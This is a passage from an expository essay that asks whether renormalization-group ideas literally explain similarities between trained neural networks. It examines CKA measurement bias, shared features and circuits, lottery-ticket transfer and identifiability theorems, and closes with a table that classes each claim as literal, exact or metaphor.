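Other measures gave a similar trend, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that much of it comes from the way researchers measured similarity. One popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities in one representation with those in the other. Consider two unrelated Gaussian representations with d dimensions each, measured on n inputs. A direct calculation gives a linear CKA score of about

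(d/n)/(1 + d/n).

In the comparison by Gröger and colleagues, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. Over this range, the score for unrelated representations rises from 0.16 to 0.89, so wide models can get a high similarity score even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the highest score between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which gives them more chances of a high score.

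Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairings of pictures and captions and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They set the zero of the scale at a level that shuffled data rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are.

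Later work narrows the claim further. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) required the models' representations to match on how similar two inputs are, as well as on whether they are neighbours. As the required match became stricter, the score fell and depended less on model capacity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports Koepke and colleagues' finding that the overlap of a fixed number of neighbours drops sharply in larger test sets. The overlap remains stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set. The nearest ten inputs out of 1,024 form a fairly broad neighbourhood, while the nearest ten out of a million would have to be alike in much finer detail. The representations therefore seem to match on broad groupings and much less on fine distinctions.

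Agreement only at coarse scales is at least the kind of pattern that an RG account would predict. To turn it into evidence, one would measure how disagreement between models varies with neighbourhood size or model size, and check whether it shrinks with the same exponent for different pairs of architectures. Gröger and colleagues tested for a trend but not for such an exponent, and they say the reason for the local agreement is an open question.

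### Features and circuits

Two networks can have similar representations without sharing individual features. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that networks often do share features, as well as the circuits (groups of connected neurons) that compute them, but they called this general claim speculative. Their examples included neurons in several image classifiers that respond to curves, and others that respond to the boundary between a finely patterned area and a smooth one.

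Small mathematical tasks allow a more exact comparison. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a set with a multiplication-like operation. Addition on a clock face is an example. A network can represent each number as an angle, add the angles and read off the answer. It can also start by multiplying every number by a constant such as 5, which puts the twelve hours in a different order and works equally well. Networks that started from different random weights generally used different versions of the same family of methods and learned them in a different order.

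Here the symmetry of the task explains why the versions differ, much as a cooling magnet can end up pointing up or down. We don't need RG to explain the shared method either, since few methods suit the task. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on permutations and disputed what the method is, arguing that these networks used a different one based on subsets of the group.

In language models, exact matches between neurons are rare. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared when neurons were active in GPT-2 models trained from five random starts, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts in the other models. These neurons were unusually easy to interpret, and some responded to a particular letter or to the position of a token. The universality claim is therefore false for most neurons if "universal features" means that the same neurons appear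 in each model.

A feature can also be spread over many neurons. Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of patterns and describe each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. In 2024 Lan and colleagues found that dictionaries from different language models had similar overall structures, well beyond chance. But in 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random initialization. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 dictionary entries, only about 30% of the features recurred. Differences between two models' dictionaries may therefore not reflect differences between the models, and a modest overlap is hard to interpret.

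Greenspan and colleagues describe how a general feature for scientists can split into features for Einstein, Turing and others as the dictionary grows. They compare this to an RG flow in which quantities that looked identical at low resolution separate at higher resolution. They also warn against treating dictionary size, or any similar setting, as the network's natural scale. The splitting shows that resolution affects which features appear, but it doesn't provide a repeated map or a fixed point. Greenspan and colleagues note that the division into relevant and irrelevant directions is sharpest near fixed points, and they regard it elsewhere as only a useful rule of thumb.

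### Lottery tickets

Pruning comes closer to the RG because it removes variables in repeated steps. Frankle and Carbin introduced the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. They trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. After several rounds, a small part of the original network, which they called a winning ticket, could often learn the task as well as the whole. Morcos and colleagues then found that winning tickets found using one image dataset often worked on others.

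Redman, Chen and colleagues (2022) treated each round of pruning and retraining as an RG step, and the transfer of tickets between tasks as a sign of universality. They tracked each layer's share of the total magnitude of the remaining weights. They called a layer relevant if its share grows from round to round, and irrelevant if its share shrinks. Tickets should then transfer between tasks with similar growth rates.

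This proposal has more of the RG's structure than most. It has a space of networks and a repeated map on that space, and retraining lets the surviving weights adjust to the loss of the others. The definition of relevance is its weak point. The layers' shares add up to 100%, so if some shrink, others must grow. Suppose two layers start with equal shares, and each round leaves 90% of the weight in one and 70% in the other. The first layer's share rises from 50% to 56%, and the layer counts as relevant although it is losing weight too. Its share also can't keep growing by the same factor, since it would exceed 100% in the sixth round.

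Growth at a constant rate can therefore describe only a limited number of rounds. For the growth rates to mean what they do in physics, one would need to find the fixed point that the networks are leaving and show that the rates predict something besides the pruning pattern. Tickets do transfer, but a sparse network suited to one image dataset may work on another because their images share many edges and textures.

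### Other explanations for similar networks

Shared data can explain a good deal of the similarity between trained models without any renormalization group flow. Two linear autoencoders trained on the same photographs will keep the same directions of greatest variance, even if one is deep and the other shallow. Large models also learn from overlapping collections of text and images. Image models and language models receive different inputs, but many of the same objects appear in photographs and captions. The experiments on random walks and simplified text show how much changing the data can alter a scaling exponent when the architecture is fixed.

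Networks also share inductive biases, meaning that their architecture and training method favor some solutions over others independently of the data. Nearly all networks learn by gradient descent, and most language models use attention. Models of different sizes from different developers can therefore still be alike in the respects that matter for learning. A convincing test of universality would deliberately vary the architecture and learning method, much as physicists compare systems as different as magnets and fluids.

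Identifiability theorems go further and show that some similarities are unavoidable. A typical language model gives token y after context x a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is its final representation and g(y) is a vector for the token. Comparing y with a reference token y₀ gives

ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)].

Suppose a second model with the same number of dimensions gives exactly the same probabilities. The right-hand sides must then agree for every context and every token. If the token vectors vary in enough directions, solving these equations shows that the second model's final representation is A·f(x), with the same matrix A for all contexts, whatever the earlier layers do. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved results of this kind in 2021.

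The theorem is exact, but a matrix that stretches one direction tenfold can change distances and even nearest neighbours, so the theorem does not predict the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found. It also assumes that the two models assign exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that two models with nearly the same output distributions can still have very different representations.

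In a table of parallels between deep learning and physics, Simon and colleagues place common inductive biases and common representations beside critical phenomena and RG flow. They also describe the detailed study of trained networks as an attempt at a biology of deep learning. Biologists, however, explain similar outcomes by convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because most other shapes create too much drag for a fast swimmer, but their different ancestry is still visible, and dolphins still have to surface to breathe.

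Convergent evolution explains similarity by shared demands and a small number of good solutions. It implies that new demands should produce new solutions, and gives no reason to expect common exponents. The RG explains similarity by showing that differences shrink under a specific transformation, at a rate one can calculate. Current evidence about features and circuits fits convergent evolution better, since methods recur when the task favours them and many details of each network persist. The question is more open for scaling laws, because the exponents exist but the theories that predict them conflict.

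### Sorting the claims

In the table below, a case is literal if it has a repeated step or rescaling under which some differences fade. It is exact in another sense if it has a theorem or a quantitative law but no RG flow between different systems. It is a metaphor if there is a real similarity but no such law is known.

| Claim | What varies | What is shared | Mechanism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
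| Wide random layers become Gaussian | Distribution of the weights | Gaussian process | Central limit theorem | Literal, with width as the scale |
| Deep random networks share exponents | Activation function within a class | Exponents and rescaled curves | Fixed point of the map between layers | Literal, before training |
| Gaussian variables can replace random features | Activation functions with the same two constants | Training and test errors | Many weak contributions, none dominant | Exact in another sense |
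| Loss falls with exponent one third | Data details and, after tuning, the optimizer | Exponent | Near ties in a softmax | Literal in the toy model, open for language models |
| Text statistics determine the data exponent | Architecture | Exponent for each dataset, rescaled curves | Longer usable context with more data | Exact in another sense, if the theory holds at larger scales |
| Loss curves collapse | Model size within a family | Normalized loss curve | Balance of two power laws | Exact in another sense: finite-size scaling |
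| Representations converge | Architecture and type of input | Some nearest neighbours | Not established | Metaphor |
| Features and circuits recur | Random start and architecture | Some features and families of methods | Probably shared data and task structure | Metaphor |
| Lottery tickets transfer | Task | A sparse network that trains well | Repeated pruning, with no known fixed point | Metaphor so far |
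| Equal predictions imply equivalent final representations | Internal computation | Representation up to a linear map | Identifiability theorem | Exact in another sense |
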